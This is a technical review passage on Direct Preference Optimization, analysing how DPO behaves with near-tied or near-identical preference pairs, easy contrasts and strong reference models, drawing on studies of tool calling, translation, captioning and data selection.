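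Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, turned this into a general argument about overfitting. If one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite reward difference. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of 0, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy near its reference. The same happens when a preference looks unanimous only because there were few raters. If raters prefer one response 80% of the time, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a single rater's choice will always look unanimous. The correct reward difference would be $\log 4$, or about 1.39, but fitting the recorded data requires an infinite one.

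The overshoot is much larger for a near-tied pair. If the true reward gap is 0.2, the label favours the wrong response 45% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin equal to that gap multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 7, whereas a margin of 3 multiplies them by about $10^{13}$.

How far this goes in practice depends on whether the model can memorise individual pairs. If a dataset contains many near-tied pairs of the same kind, their contradictory labels partly cancel in the shared parameters, much as they would if many raters had labelled one pair. Repeated passes over a small dataset make memorisation easier. Saturation also slows the margin's growth, and developers can stop training before it becomes large. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested their argument only on small bandit problems, where the model chooses among a few fixed options, so their experiments do not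 show how severe the effect is in language models.

They also explain why RLHF may suffer less. Developers usually regularise the separate reward model, so its rewards stay finite even when the labels are unanimous. DPO has no such stage. (The remedy they propose, IPO, uses a loss with a finite target margin.)

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) propose *PLC-DPO*, which compares each pair's current margin with a running average to estimate whether its label is right, reversed or uninformative. For uninformative pairs, it adds a loss that is lowest at a margin of 0. They replaced up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback with ties, meaning pairs whose responses had exactly equal scores, and retrained with each method. Against DPO trained on the same data, PLC-DPO's win rate rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30%. RE-PO, which can reweight or reverse labels but doesn't treat ties differently,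 reached only 51.6%.

That is good evidence that DPO handles ties badly when there are many. Ties mattered less on the unaltered data. Removing the treatment of ties lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the ability to reverse labels lowered it to 51.6%. But the two problems overlap, because wrong labels are most common among near-tied pairs. The margin is also a weak detector of ties. On a dataset with several human ratings per pair, the average weight PLC-DPO gave to "uninformative" rose only from 0.081 for unanimous pairs to 0.100 for pairs that most raters called ties.

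*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It uses a separately trained reward model to estimate the reward gap between the outputs in each pair, then gives more weight in training to pairs with small gaps and less to pairs with large ones, because Rho considers subtle differences the most informative. Rho acknowledges that this risks overfitting to noise, but the extra weight disappears as the estimated gap approaches 0, which limits the risk.

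Whether to give a close pair more weight in training depends on why it looks close. A reward model might give two tool calls almost the same score because they share nearly all their text, even though one is better, and then extra weight would help. If two essays are equally good, the preference between them is arbitrary, and extra weight would make the model learn more from noise. You can't tell these cases apart from the estimated gap alone.

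### When the contrast is too easy

Strong models can also gain little from DPO when the labels are perfect and the responses are easy to tell apart. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) trained three models from 2024 on questions from US medical licensing exams. The models had to write out the answer instead of picking a letter. DPO used the correct answer as the chosen response and one of the three wrong options, picked at random, as the rejected response.

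The table gives results on 500 test questions. Exact match is the share of answers that reproduce the reference text. Token F1 measures word overlap and gives partial credit.

| Model | Exact match before training | After SFT | After DPO | Token F1 after SFT | Token F1 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 56.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% | 0.134 | 0.099 |
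| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% | 0.124 | 0.113 |

On exact match, DPO scored 8 points below SFT for Phi-3-mini and 14 below for Qwen2.5-7B, but 7 above for Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of the three before training. Tanna and Jindal conclude that a model that already knows the subject well learns little from a random wrong answer. A near miss, such as warfarin when the answer is heparin, would test more precise knowledge.

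The training loss fits that explanation. Around step 400 it had dropped to 0.066 for Phi-3-mini and 0.030 for Qwen2.5-7B. If every pair had those losses, the weights would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.064 and 0.030, so the pairs had almost stopped contributing. The paper interprets the drop, and a later rise to a plateau, as reward hacking followed by mode collapse. The drop alone needs no such explanation, because consistent labels and easily separated answers make the margin grow quickly. (The paper also credits Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues with predicting that random negatives would harm DPO. Their argument is about labels that always agree, which is true of these pairs, and not about how anyone picks the wrong answers.)

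But the comparison with SFT exaggerates how much the starting model's strength matters. DPO's scores are within 4 points of one another across the three models, while SFT's span more than 20, so most of the variation in the difference comes from how well SFT worked. DPO gained 4, 6.5 and 23.5 points over the untrained models, which does suggest that it helped the weakest model more. On token F1, the paper's main measure, DPO scored below SFT for all three models, including the weakest.

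Several features of the set-up limit what one can infer. The models come from three different families, each DPO result is from one run, and with 500 questions a difference of 7 points has a standard error of about 3. Training also used LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights and freezes the rest. The paper doesn't state whether DPO began from the SFT models or the original ones, so DPO may have destroyed much of what SFT had taught the two stronger models, or it may only have taught them less than SFT did. No run used near misses as rejected answers, so the claim that they would have worked better is untested.

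### What the reference model already knows

DPO measures each margin relative to the reference model, so its loss doesn't reflect how well that model already ranks a pair. Jang (2024), in *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)*, regards this as a basic flaw. The reference model might rank one pair well and another wrongly. If training then raises the log-probability of both chosen responses by the same amount and leaves the rejected ones unchanged, both pairs end up with the same DPO loss, even though the first needed little training and the second may need much more.

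MIPO estimates how well the reference model handles a pair from the difference in average log-probability per token:

$$K = \frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{|y_r|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. It also uses per-token averages for the model in training, and replaces the reference gap in the loss with $\log(1+e^K)$. This is close to $K$ when $K$ is large and close to 0 when $K$ is very negative, so it acts as a smooth version of the clipping in HyPO.

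Jang compared the 20% of evaluation pairs with the highest $K$ to the 20% with the lowest. Under DPO, the chosen response's per-token advantage grew a lot in the high-$K$ pairs, which the reference model already handled well, and shrank in the low-$K$ pairs, which it handled badly. MIPO instead increased the advantage clearly in the low-$K$ pairs and only slightly in the high-$K$ pairs. The pattern appeared in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

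So DPO did much of its training where the model needed it least. One reason may be that training sharpens the model's predictions, which widens existing gaps, including those that favour the rejected response. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, MIPO scored 34.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for answer length, compared with 25.1% for DPO. When the model itself had written the responses in the training pairs, MIPO's lead was smaller, at 43.6% to 40.3%.

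Jang concedes that a low $K$ can mean either that the model has learned a pair badly or that the two responses barely differ. This ambiguity is a serious weakness when the pairs are nearly identical. Suppose the tool call has 40 tokens and the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.97 and the wrong one 0.02. $K$ is then only about 0.1, so the model would seem to barely distinguish the two calls, even though it gives the right one about 48 times the probability of the wrong one.

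### Small gains after supervised fine-tuning

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, measured how much DPO adds after thorough SFT. They trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. DPO raised the best SFT model's accuracy from 89.87% to 90.05%. When DPO started after only three epochs of SFT, accuracy reached 89.77%. Three epochs of SFT alone had given 89.24% in a separate run, so DPO seems to have added about half a percentage point to the weaker starting model and a fifth of a point to the stronger one.

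This is the rare comparison that varies the starting strength while keeping the model and the data the same. Unfortunately, it says little about DPO, because the loss in the paper omits the reference model. With only two possible labels, the difference between their log-probabilities is the difference between their scores, $z_c - z_r$. The two losses are then

$$\text{SFT: } -\log\sigma(z_c - z_r), \qquad \text{DPO as written: } -\log\sigma\big(\beta(z_c - z_r)\big)$$

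The DPO and SFT losses here are identical except for the constant $\beta$. The DPO stage therefore amounted to more supervised training with a rescaled loss, and the shrinking gain mainly shows that the model was approaching the best accuracy it could reach on this task. That also explains why DPO without prior SFT did almost as well, at 89.46%.

Feng and Yang's other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original text as the chosen response and the model's attempt as the rejected one. DPO raised chrF, a measure of character overlap with the original, by 0.19 points with 97 pairs and by 0.28 with 65. The SFT model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28 across random seeds, so these gains could be noise. A set of 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts produced no gain. The model's verse was often incoherent, and these results reflect the shortage of data more than the strength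 of the starting model. Feng and Yang themselves point to the small model and dataset.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests more modern models with online DPO, where the current model writes new responses throughout training. It compares random pairs with pairs chosen for uncertain prompts and large differences in implicit reward. With Qwen3-1.7B and a strong reward model as the judge, both approaches beat the SFT model in only about 50% to 60% of comparisons. Choosing pairs took roughly 20 times as long per training cycle as using random ones. Oh and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to strong pretraining, which leaves little for careful selection to add.

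Their selection rule is another possible explanation. All implicit rewards are 0 at the start of training, so the rule cannot distinguish between pairs until training has changed the model. With a weak judge, win rates often exceeded 90%, while accuracy on general benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points, so the low win rates don't show that DPO was unable to change the models further. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how much frontier models could gain.

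A strong starting model can still learn from well-chosen pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on a strong model's outputs hurt a model that was already good, but pairing the same outputs with worse ones provided a useful signal. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) finds that a model can improve even when both responses in a pair are weaker than its own.

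## What has been observed in tool calling, translation and other precise tasks

The most direct report of DPO failing on near-identical pairs comes from tool calling. In May 2025, Cui and colleagues at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology described HiTEC, a method built around a checklist of common mistakes. They took correct calls from a public dataset, xlam-function-calling-60k, and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, introduce one mistake from the checklist into each, such as a missing required argument, an empty value or a value of the wrong type.

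When the team ran DPO on these pairs, the gradient norm approached zero. The probability of the faulty calls fell, as intended, but so did the probability of the correct ones.

### What the HiTEC run establishes

Cui and colleagues reason that two tool calls differing in one token have almost the same log-probability, so the margin is about 0 and the gradient vanishes. As shown earlier, a margin near 0 doesn't by itself make the gradient small. But the two calls' contributions to the gradient can cancel, so Cui and colleagues may still be right that it vanishes.

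But a gradient norm also shrinks when DPO separates the pairs, because the weight on each pair then falls (saturation). This could happen here, since some mistakes on the checklist are easy to spot, such as renaming the fields of the call or putting a sentence of English in front of it. The two explanations can be distinguished by the loss, which stays near 0.693 under cancellation and approaches 0 under saturation. Cui and colleagues favour cancellation, as their derivation assumes a margin near 0. Whatever the cause, the log-probabilities of both calls moved, so the updates were large enough to change the model.

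The team then switched to Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on responses individually labelled good or bad instead of on pairs. The table shows average F1 scores for tool names and arguments over five test sets. All the models date from 2024. The table compares the Llama models with their untuned versions, and the Qwen models with Hammer 2.0, Qwen2.5 models that another team had tuned for tool calling.

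| Model | Comparison model | After KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.3 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 53.5 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1 | 73.7 |

The paper doesn't name the model trained with DPO or report a score for it. It also has no run with SFT on the correct calls alone. The table therefore shows that KTO can teach tool calling, but not that it does so better than DPO on the same pairs. Part of the improvement didn't need training, since putting the checklist in the prompt raised Llama 3 8B from 48.3 to 65.5, although Llama 3.1 8B gained less than 2 points that way.

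Cui and colleagues compared KTO with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that used a reward model trained on the same faulty calls. On the Seal-Tools test set, the 7B Qwen model scored 8.2 with PPO and 89.3 with KTO. The 1.5B model scored 2.2 with PPO, down from 37.3 before any training. The reward model had given a high score to an output full of formatting errors and stray code, so this comparison mostly shows that the PPO run had failed.

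### DPO scores on other checkable tasks

In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), DPO averaged 74.3% on nine measures from BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark, while SFT with near-miss negatives averaged 78.6%. About 70% of that difference comes from two tests of whether a model recognises that no available tool fits the request. DPO scored 69.2% and 70.7% on these, against 89.6% and 77.6% for SFT. DPO was marginally ahead at picking the right function from several, at 95.5% to 95.0%. Its main weakness was therefore calling a tool when it should have called none, which is a different problem from getting one argument wrong.

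In *FinTrace* (2026), which trains models to answer financial questions with a pool of 30 tools, the result depends on model size:

| Model size | Tool-calling F1 before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 32B | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

DPO did slightly worse than SFT on every measure with the smaller model, but it gave the larger model its biggest improvement in final answers. The paper's explanation is that only the larger model was accurate enough with tools to use the correction. If so, a stronger starting model helped DPO here, the reverse of what Tanna and Jindal found with medical questions.

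DPO also improved on SFT in *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models on logic problems with solutions that a program can check. It hardly changed which problems the models could solve. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO models both solved 7,213 problems at least once, while the DPO model alone solved another 25 and the SFT model alone another 8. DPO instead made the models more reliable, raising the rate of verified correct solutions by 4.6 percentage points at 27 billion parameters. DPO can therefore work on tasks with exact answers, and the trouble in HiTEC must come from something more specific, such as the pairs or the training settings.

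### Over-rejection in translation

In *X-ALMA* (ICLR 2025), Xu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter translation model built from Llama 2 (2023). The rejected response was always the model's own translation, and the chosen response was either a human reference translation or GPT-4o's correction of it. According to the paper, such pairs often differ by only a few words, so rejecting one translation also rejects most of the wording of the other. The model then drifts away from the style of the preferred translations, which Xu and colleagues call over-rejection.

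The comparison of training methods covered six languages: Chinese, Estonian, Finnish, Georgian, Japanese and Korean. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. XCOMET is a trained model that rates translation quality.

| Method | BLEU, from English | XCOMET, from English | BLEU, into English | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.5 | 80.3 | 32.1 | 77.4 |
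| DPO | 0.7 | 51.1 | 7.1 | 64.6 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 23.5 | 80.0 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 79.2 | 26.4 | 76.5 |
| X-ALMA's own method | 27.8 | 81.3 | 32.2 | 78.4 |

The third row is the clearest case of over-rejection. The translations shared less wording with the references but were rated about as good as before, so the model was expressing the same meaning in other words. Xu and colleagues studied translations from Chinese by a similar method and found that most of these changes were harmless, though a few introduced errors. With plain DPO, the quality ratings collapsed, and the BLEU score of 0.7 means that the output shared almost no wording with the references.

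X-ALMA's own method penalises the rejected translation less when the model assigns similar probabilities to the preferred and rejected translations. It avoided the damage, but scored only about 1 XCOMET point higher than SFT in each translation direction.

Likelihood displacement would explain these results well, since the chosen translations could lose probability to rewordings. But Xu and colleagues inferred over-rejection from the scores and didn't track log-probabilities during training.

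It is also doubtful that most of the pairs were near-identical. On test sentences, the SFT model's translations from English scored only 26.5 BLEU against the references, so the translations and references differed by far more than a few words. If the training sentences were like the test sentences, the pairs built from references must also have differed a lot. The pairs with GPT-4o's corrections were probably closer, but the team made those only for languages with plenty of data.

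Xu and colleagues also measured the similarity of the two responses in each pair by comparing their log-probabilities. In 80% of translation pairs the difference was at most 20, compared with about 300 for open-ended questions. These log-probabilities are summed over whole responses, so part of the contrast may reflect the greater length of the open-ended answers.

### When the preferred translation is worse than the model's own

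Even the chosen response can be a poor training target when the starting model is already strong. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS 120B on corrections that human editors had made to the output of older translation systems at Amazon, with the corrected text as the chosen response and the old output as the rejected one. GPT-OSS 120B's own translations were already better than the corrected text in most respects, but the corrections still contained useful information about style.

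These pairs were not nearly identical. In the English–Hindi data, turning the old output into the corrected version took an average of about 43 edits per 100 words. The corrected text still kept much of the old system's wording and was closer to the old output than to the new model's translation.

Dhaipule and colleagues measured the share of translations that passed all seven of their quality checks, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. StalePO combines three additions to the loss. One rewards lowering the probability of both responses, another penalises any fall in the probability of the model's own original translation, and the last limits how far the predictions shift at each token. The other methods in the table use some or none of these.

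| Method | Pushes both responses down | Protects the model's own translation | Token-level limit | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | no | no | −0.4 |
| TDPO | no | no | yes | +0.5 |
| BAPO | no | yes | no | −0.2 |
| APO-Down | yes | no | no | +0.6 |
| BAPO-Down | yes | yes | no | +7.4 |
| StalePO | yes | yes | yes | +14.9 |

SFT on the corrected translations gained only 1.8 points, which supports the view that the model shouldn't imitate them. Professional translators checked 2,000 of the English–Hindi segments and found a 13.8-point improvement for StalePO. StalePO gained 4.6 points on English–Turkish, while DPO lost 0.2.

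StalePO deliberately lowers the probability of the chosen response, which shows that such a fall is not always a fault. The fall helped only when the loss also protected the model's own translations, so that the lost probability could move to good translations. The paper describes all three additions as jointly necessary, but BAPO-Down gained 7.4 points with only two of them. StalePO also reduced accuracy, one of the seven checks, by 5.4 points according to the judge model and 3.5 according to the translators, mostly because the model left some phrases untranslated.

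After DPO, the translations were slightly closer to the human corrections. BLEU measured against those corrections rose from 37.4 to 39.1, but the pass rate didn't rise with it. The reported uncertainties come from repeated sampling of one trained model per method, so they don't include variation between training runs.

### Falling rewards in video captioning and reasoning

In video captioning, DPO lowered the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses, even though they differed clearly in quality. In *SynPO*, Dang, Ye and colleagues (2025) had the 2024 model AuroraCap write ten detailed captions for each video. A language model scored them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. On a separate video description benchmark, captions selected as best averaged 2.26 and those selected as worst averaged 1.62.

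During DPO, the rewards for the chosen and rejected captions fell together, particularly at higher learning rates. Dang and colleagues found that the rejected captions produced larger gradients than the chosen ones as training went on. This matches the condition derived earlier, that a chosen response can lose probability only if its gradient is smaller than the rejected response's. Their explanation relies on the derivative of the logarithm and has the same flaw as the earlier arguments from the ratio of derivatives.

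Unlike the rewards, caption quality rose quickly at first and overtook the SFT model's, then fell below it. For the final comparison, the team used the checkpoint with the best validation score. On the description benchmark, DPO scored 2.23, against 2.18 for SFT and 2.00 before training. On captions of videos from two other datasets, DPO and SFT scored within 0.03 of each other. SynPO, which drops the reference model and adds a term for fluent language, scored between 2.41 and 2.44 on all three. DPO could therefore still bring a small improvement while both rewards fell, as long as training stopped in time.

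*ChainPrune* (2026) describes a decline in reasoning performance when DPO trains models to prefer shorter solutions. In one of its pairs, both responses solve the equation $3^{x^2+4x+4} = 9^{x+2}$ with identical mathematical steps but introduce them in different words. The paper attributes the decline to the tendency of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities to rise or fall together. A filter based on matching text could easily miss such pairs because the responses are alike in their reasoning rather than their wording.

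### A better guide to checkpoints in multi-turn tool use

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, looked for a signal that would identify a good checkpoint. Tang used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline, a shop, a telecoms company or a bank. For tasks that Qwen3.5-9B had sometimes completed and sometimes failed, Tang found the turn at which a successful and a failed attempt took different actions. The successful attempt's action became the chosen response, and the failed attempt's action the rejected one.

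This produced 161 pairs. One of the two methods used to find them discarded pairs of actions whose text was more than 80% alike. The two calls to `find_n_largest_numbers` are about 99% alike, so that filter would have discarded them.

Tang trained with 16 combinations of $\beta$, learning rate and number of steps, and gives details for three:

| β | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result on tau2-bench |
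|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | best overall score |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | severe losses in airline and retail |

The last run had the best margin and accuracy but did the most damage. Across the 16 runs, a positive chosen reward was the most useful sign of a good checkpoint. If the logged rewards follow the paper's formula, which leaves out $\beta$, chosen actions in the last run had about 31% of their original probability. If the logged values include $\beta$, as they do in Hugging Face's trainer, the fraction is closer to 1 in 2,300.

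The chosen reward may mainly be a measure of overtraining. The first two runs differ only in the number of steps. With 8 pairs per step, 100 steps amount to about five passes over the data and 150 to more than seven. A developer could use the chosen reward to decide when to stop even if its fall doesn't cause the damage.

The best run raised the average score only slightly, from 0.338 to 0.355, and banking had scored just 0.058 before DPO, so its score could not fall much. Tang built the pairs from the same 375 tasks used for testing and chose the best of 16 runs by their scores on those tasks, which would tend to inflate the gain. The damage in the other runs is harder to dismiss, because tuning on the test tasks should have made the results look better.

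Tang also encountered two problems unrelated to similarity. An earlier version of DPO, trained without the planning instructions that the agent received in use, lowered the average score from 0.349 to 0.296. And when Tang checked candidate pairs against the benchmark's records of correct actions, 57% of the retail pairs failed, because either the successful attempt already contained a mistake or the "rejected" action was correct.

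### Reading a training log

The same curve can have several causes, so each pattern in the table below needs a further check. When both rewards fall, for example, the effect on performance can range from a slight improvement, as in video captioning, to the severe declines seen on tau2-bench.

If the gradient is small and the loss stays near 0.693, truncation is worth ruling out first. A trainer that cuts off the end of long examples may remove both responses, which leaves the pair with a gradient of exactly 0. Tang's procedure accepted examples of up to 8,192 tokens but trained with a limit of 4,096, so some may have lost text. One can then measure the gradients of individual pairs. If these are large but their average is small, the pairs are pulling the model in opposing directions.

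A loss near zero early in training usually means the pairs are easy to separate, as with the random wrong answers in Tanna and Jindal's medical questions. The model may have learned the intended difference, or only something superficial such as length or format.

Held-out accuracy near 50% is informative only if it is measured on enough pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a true accuracy of 58% could easily look like chance. The checks for held-out accuracy near 50% and for an early loss near zero follow from how the loss works, and have less direct evidence than the other checks.

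| Pattern in the log | Likely causes | Check that would confirm the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards fall while the margin grows | Likelihood displacement, often made worse by a high learning rate or too many steps | Sample outputs from several checkpoints and score them. If only one output is correct, track its log-probability. |
| Small gradient norm, loss near 0.693 | Cancellation within pairs, contradictory pairs, or truncated responses | Inspect the text after truncation, then compare the gradient norms of single pairs with that of the batch. |
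| Loss near zero early on | Pairs that are too easy to separate, or a β or learning rate set too high | Test on held-out pairs matched for length and format. If accuracy holds up, repeat with a lower β or learning rate. |
| Training accuracy rises, held-out accuracy stays near 50% | Memorised pairs, or labels that are close to random | Have a second judge relabel a sample. Agreement near 50% points to the labels, and high agreement to memorisation. |

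## Which preference pairs to train on

Training on other pairs is one way to avoid DPO's trouble with similar responses, but researchers disagree about which pairs to choose. Some discard pairs with small differences, while others train almost exclusively on them. They also measure the difference in different ways, using the score gap, the DPO margin under an already trained model, or the distance between the two texts.

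### What happens as the score gap shrinks

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap (the "margin" in the title), based on a language model's ratings. They then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, separately on 5,000 pairs from each group. With smaller gaps, win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were lower, the training loss fell more slowly and the DPO margins stayed smaller.

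Noisy labels would produce this pattern, but so could differences in the quality of the chosen responses. A response can beat another by a wide gap only if its own score is well above the bottom of the scale, so the chosen responses in the wide-gap group were probably better.

*When Data is the Algorithm* combines five public preference datasets into one, UltraMix, after using a reward model to check their labels and removing noisy or redundant pairs. UltraMix was 30% smaller than the best of the five and gave better results on key benchmarks, but the filtering changed several properties of the data at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

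Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* by scoring UltraFeedback responses with a reward model and building pairs in which the score gap and the quality of the chosen response varied independently. They then trained a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already been through SFT.

| What changed | What stayed about the same | Gain in length-corrected win rate (points) |
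|---|---|---|
| Chosen score rose by 2.2 | Score gap, at 3.5 | 8.7 |
| Chosen score rose by 3.0 | Score gap, at 1.4 | 7.1 |
| Score gap widened from 1.9 to 3.5 | Chosen responses (identical) | 1.4 |
| Score gap widened from 1.3 to 4.5 | Chosen responses (identical) | 0.8 |

Each one-point increase in the chosen response's reward-model score raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 percentage points, while each one-point increase in the gap between the chosen and rejected scores raised it by only 0.3 to 0.9. The rejected responses also improved in the first two rows, but another comparison also suggests that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap. When the worst available response was always rejected, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response went from second-worst to best. When the best response was always chosen, the win rate rose only from 33.6% to 36.5%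 as the rejected response went from second-best to worst.

These results don't show that near-tied pairs train well, because even the smallest average gap was 1.3 points. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, covered a wider range. They had each of four models write 200 responses to every prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score μ and to one and two standard deviations σ on either side of it. Every possible pairing of these gave 21 datasets, and so 84 DPO runs across the four models. The table shows length-corrected win rates (%) for the runs in which the highest-scoring response was the chosen one.

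| Rejected response | Llama 3 8B after SFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B after SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| μ − 2σ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| μ − σ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| μ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| μ + σ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| μ + 2σ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

The bottom row has the smallest score gaps and the worst result for every model. The chosen responses were the same throughout, so their quality can't explain the drop. The gap mattered much less over the middle of the range, except for Mistral 7B Instruct. That agrees with the results of Pan and colleagues, whose pairs seem to have come mostly from that part of the range.

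A good chosen response doesn't make a pair useful for training if the rejected response is equally good. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had equal scores. Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses were good, and to 2.9% when both were poor.

More surprisingly, the top row of the table shows that rejecting the worst of 200 responses gave a lower win rate than rejecting one at μ − 2σ in all four models. Developers commonly pair a model's best sample with its worst, and the worst becomes more extreme as they draw more samples. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 5 lies on average 1.2σ below the mean, and the lowest of 200 lies 2.7σ below it. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the pairs with the worst response also had the lowest training loss. That would resemble the case of the random wrong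 answers to medical questions.

Their remedy is to choose the best of all the samples but reject the worst of only five. With 400 samples from Llama 3 8B Instruct, this raised the length-corrected win rate from 42.0% to 49.1%. An earlier team had already reached 48.2% with best-against-worst pairs from five samples, so most of the benefit lay in avoiding the damage. (The paper treats the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. It lies closer to μ − σ, which worked almost as well for the Llama models.)

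### How two weak responses can improve a model

Pan and colleagues also derive which model DPO would produce if training could reach the lowest possible loss. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution $P_c$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $P_r$. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the odds that the dataset prefers $a$ are then $P_c(a)P_r(b)$ to $P_c(b)P_r(a)$. The average loss is lowest when the margin equals the logarithm of these odds, which gives

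$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{P_c(y)}{P_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the model can become. The formula doesn't actually imply such a limit. Suppose the chosen answers are right 60% of the time, the rejected answers 40%, and the reference model's own answers 70%. With $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of being right, 7 to 3, by 2.25. The resulting model is right 84% of the time, although both sources of training data were worse than the model was at the start. SFT on the chosen answers would have pulled it down towards 60%. (A real run falls well short of the ideal. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula would predict over 99.9%.)

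Geng and colleagues demonstrated this kind of improvement in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model had written the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model the rejected one. SFT on such weak responses made models worse, but preference training on the pairs produced a model that matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3 is an open model built from the same base with help from much stronger models such as GPT-4o.

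The developers of Olmo 3 applied the idea to reasoning, with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The September 2026 coding experiments in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* fit the same pattern, since rejected programs from a much smaller model worked better.

Pan and colleagues also found that DPO can amount to little more than SFT on the chosen responses. This is compatible with the results above, because it applies to the case where the current model keeps writing the rejected responses. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own outputs, because their probabilities always add up to 1. While each pair's weight stays close to 1/2, the rejected term therefore averages out and the chosen term remains. In their experiment on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen responses.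 When a different, weaker model writes the rejected responses, the rejected term no longer averages out, so DPO can teach something that SFT cannot.

Labelling responses by which model wrote them is easy but can make the trained model worse. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, built pairs in which Gemma 2 9B always supplied the chosen response and Mistral 7B the rejected one. DPO on these pairs lowered the win rate of Llama 3.2 1B from 14.2% to 10.3%. When a reward model labelled the same responses, the win rate rose to 20.0%. The two source models wrote in different styles (one used more emojis, for instance), and the trained model picked up the style. Geng and colleagues and the Olmo 3 team took both responses from models of a single family, which probably kept such differences small.

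### Two studies that keep opposite ends of the same scale

Two papers contradict each other more directly. Both rank pairs by a DPO margin, computed with models other than the one in the final training run. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the half of the data with the largest margins, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) keeps the tenth with the smallest margins.

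Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset at random into two halves, trains a model with DPO on each half and computes that model's loss on the pairs in the other half. After three such splits, it averages the losses for each pair, discards the half of the data with the highest averages and trains on the rest, from lowest loss to highest. A high loss means a small or negative margin, but it doesn't reliably indicate a small score gap, since response lengths and score gaps overlapped heavily between easy and difficult pairs.

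DPO on all the data gave Mistral 7B a length-corrected win rate of 15.1% on AlpacaEval 2, and Selective DPO raised it to 27.1%. For Llama 3 8B, the rate rose from 18.2% to 24.9%. Among Qwen2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. Gao and colleagues infer that difficult pairs exceed a small model's capacity.

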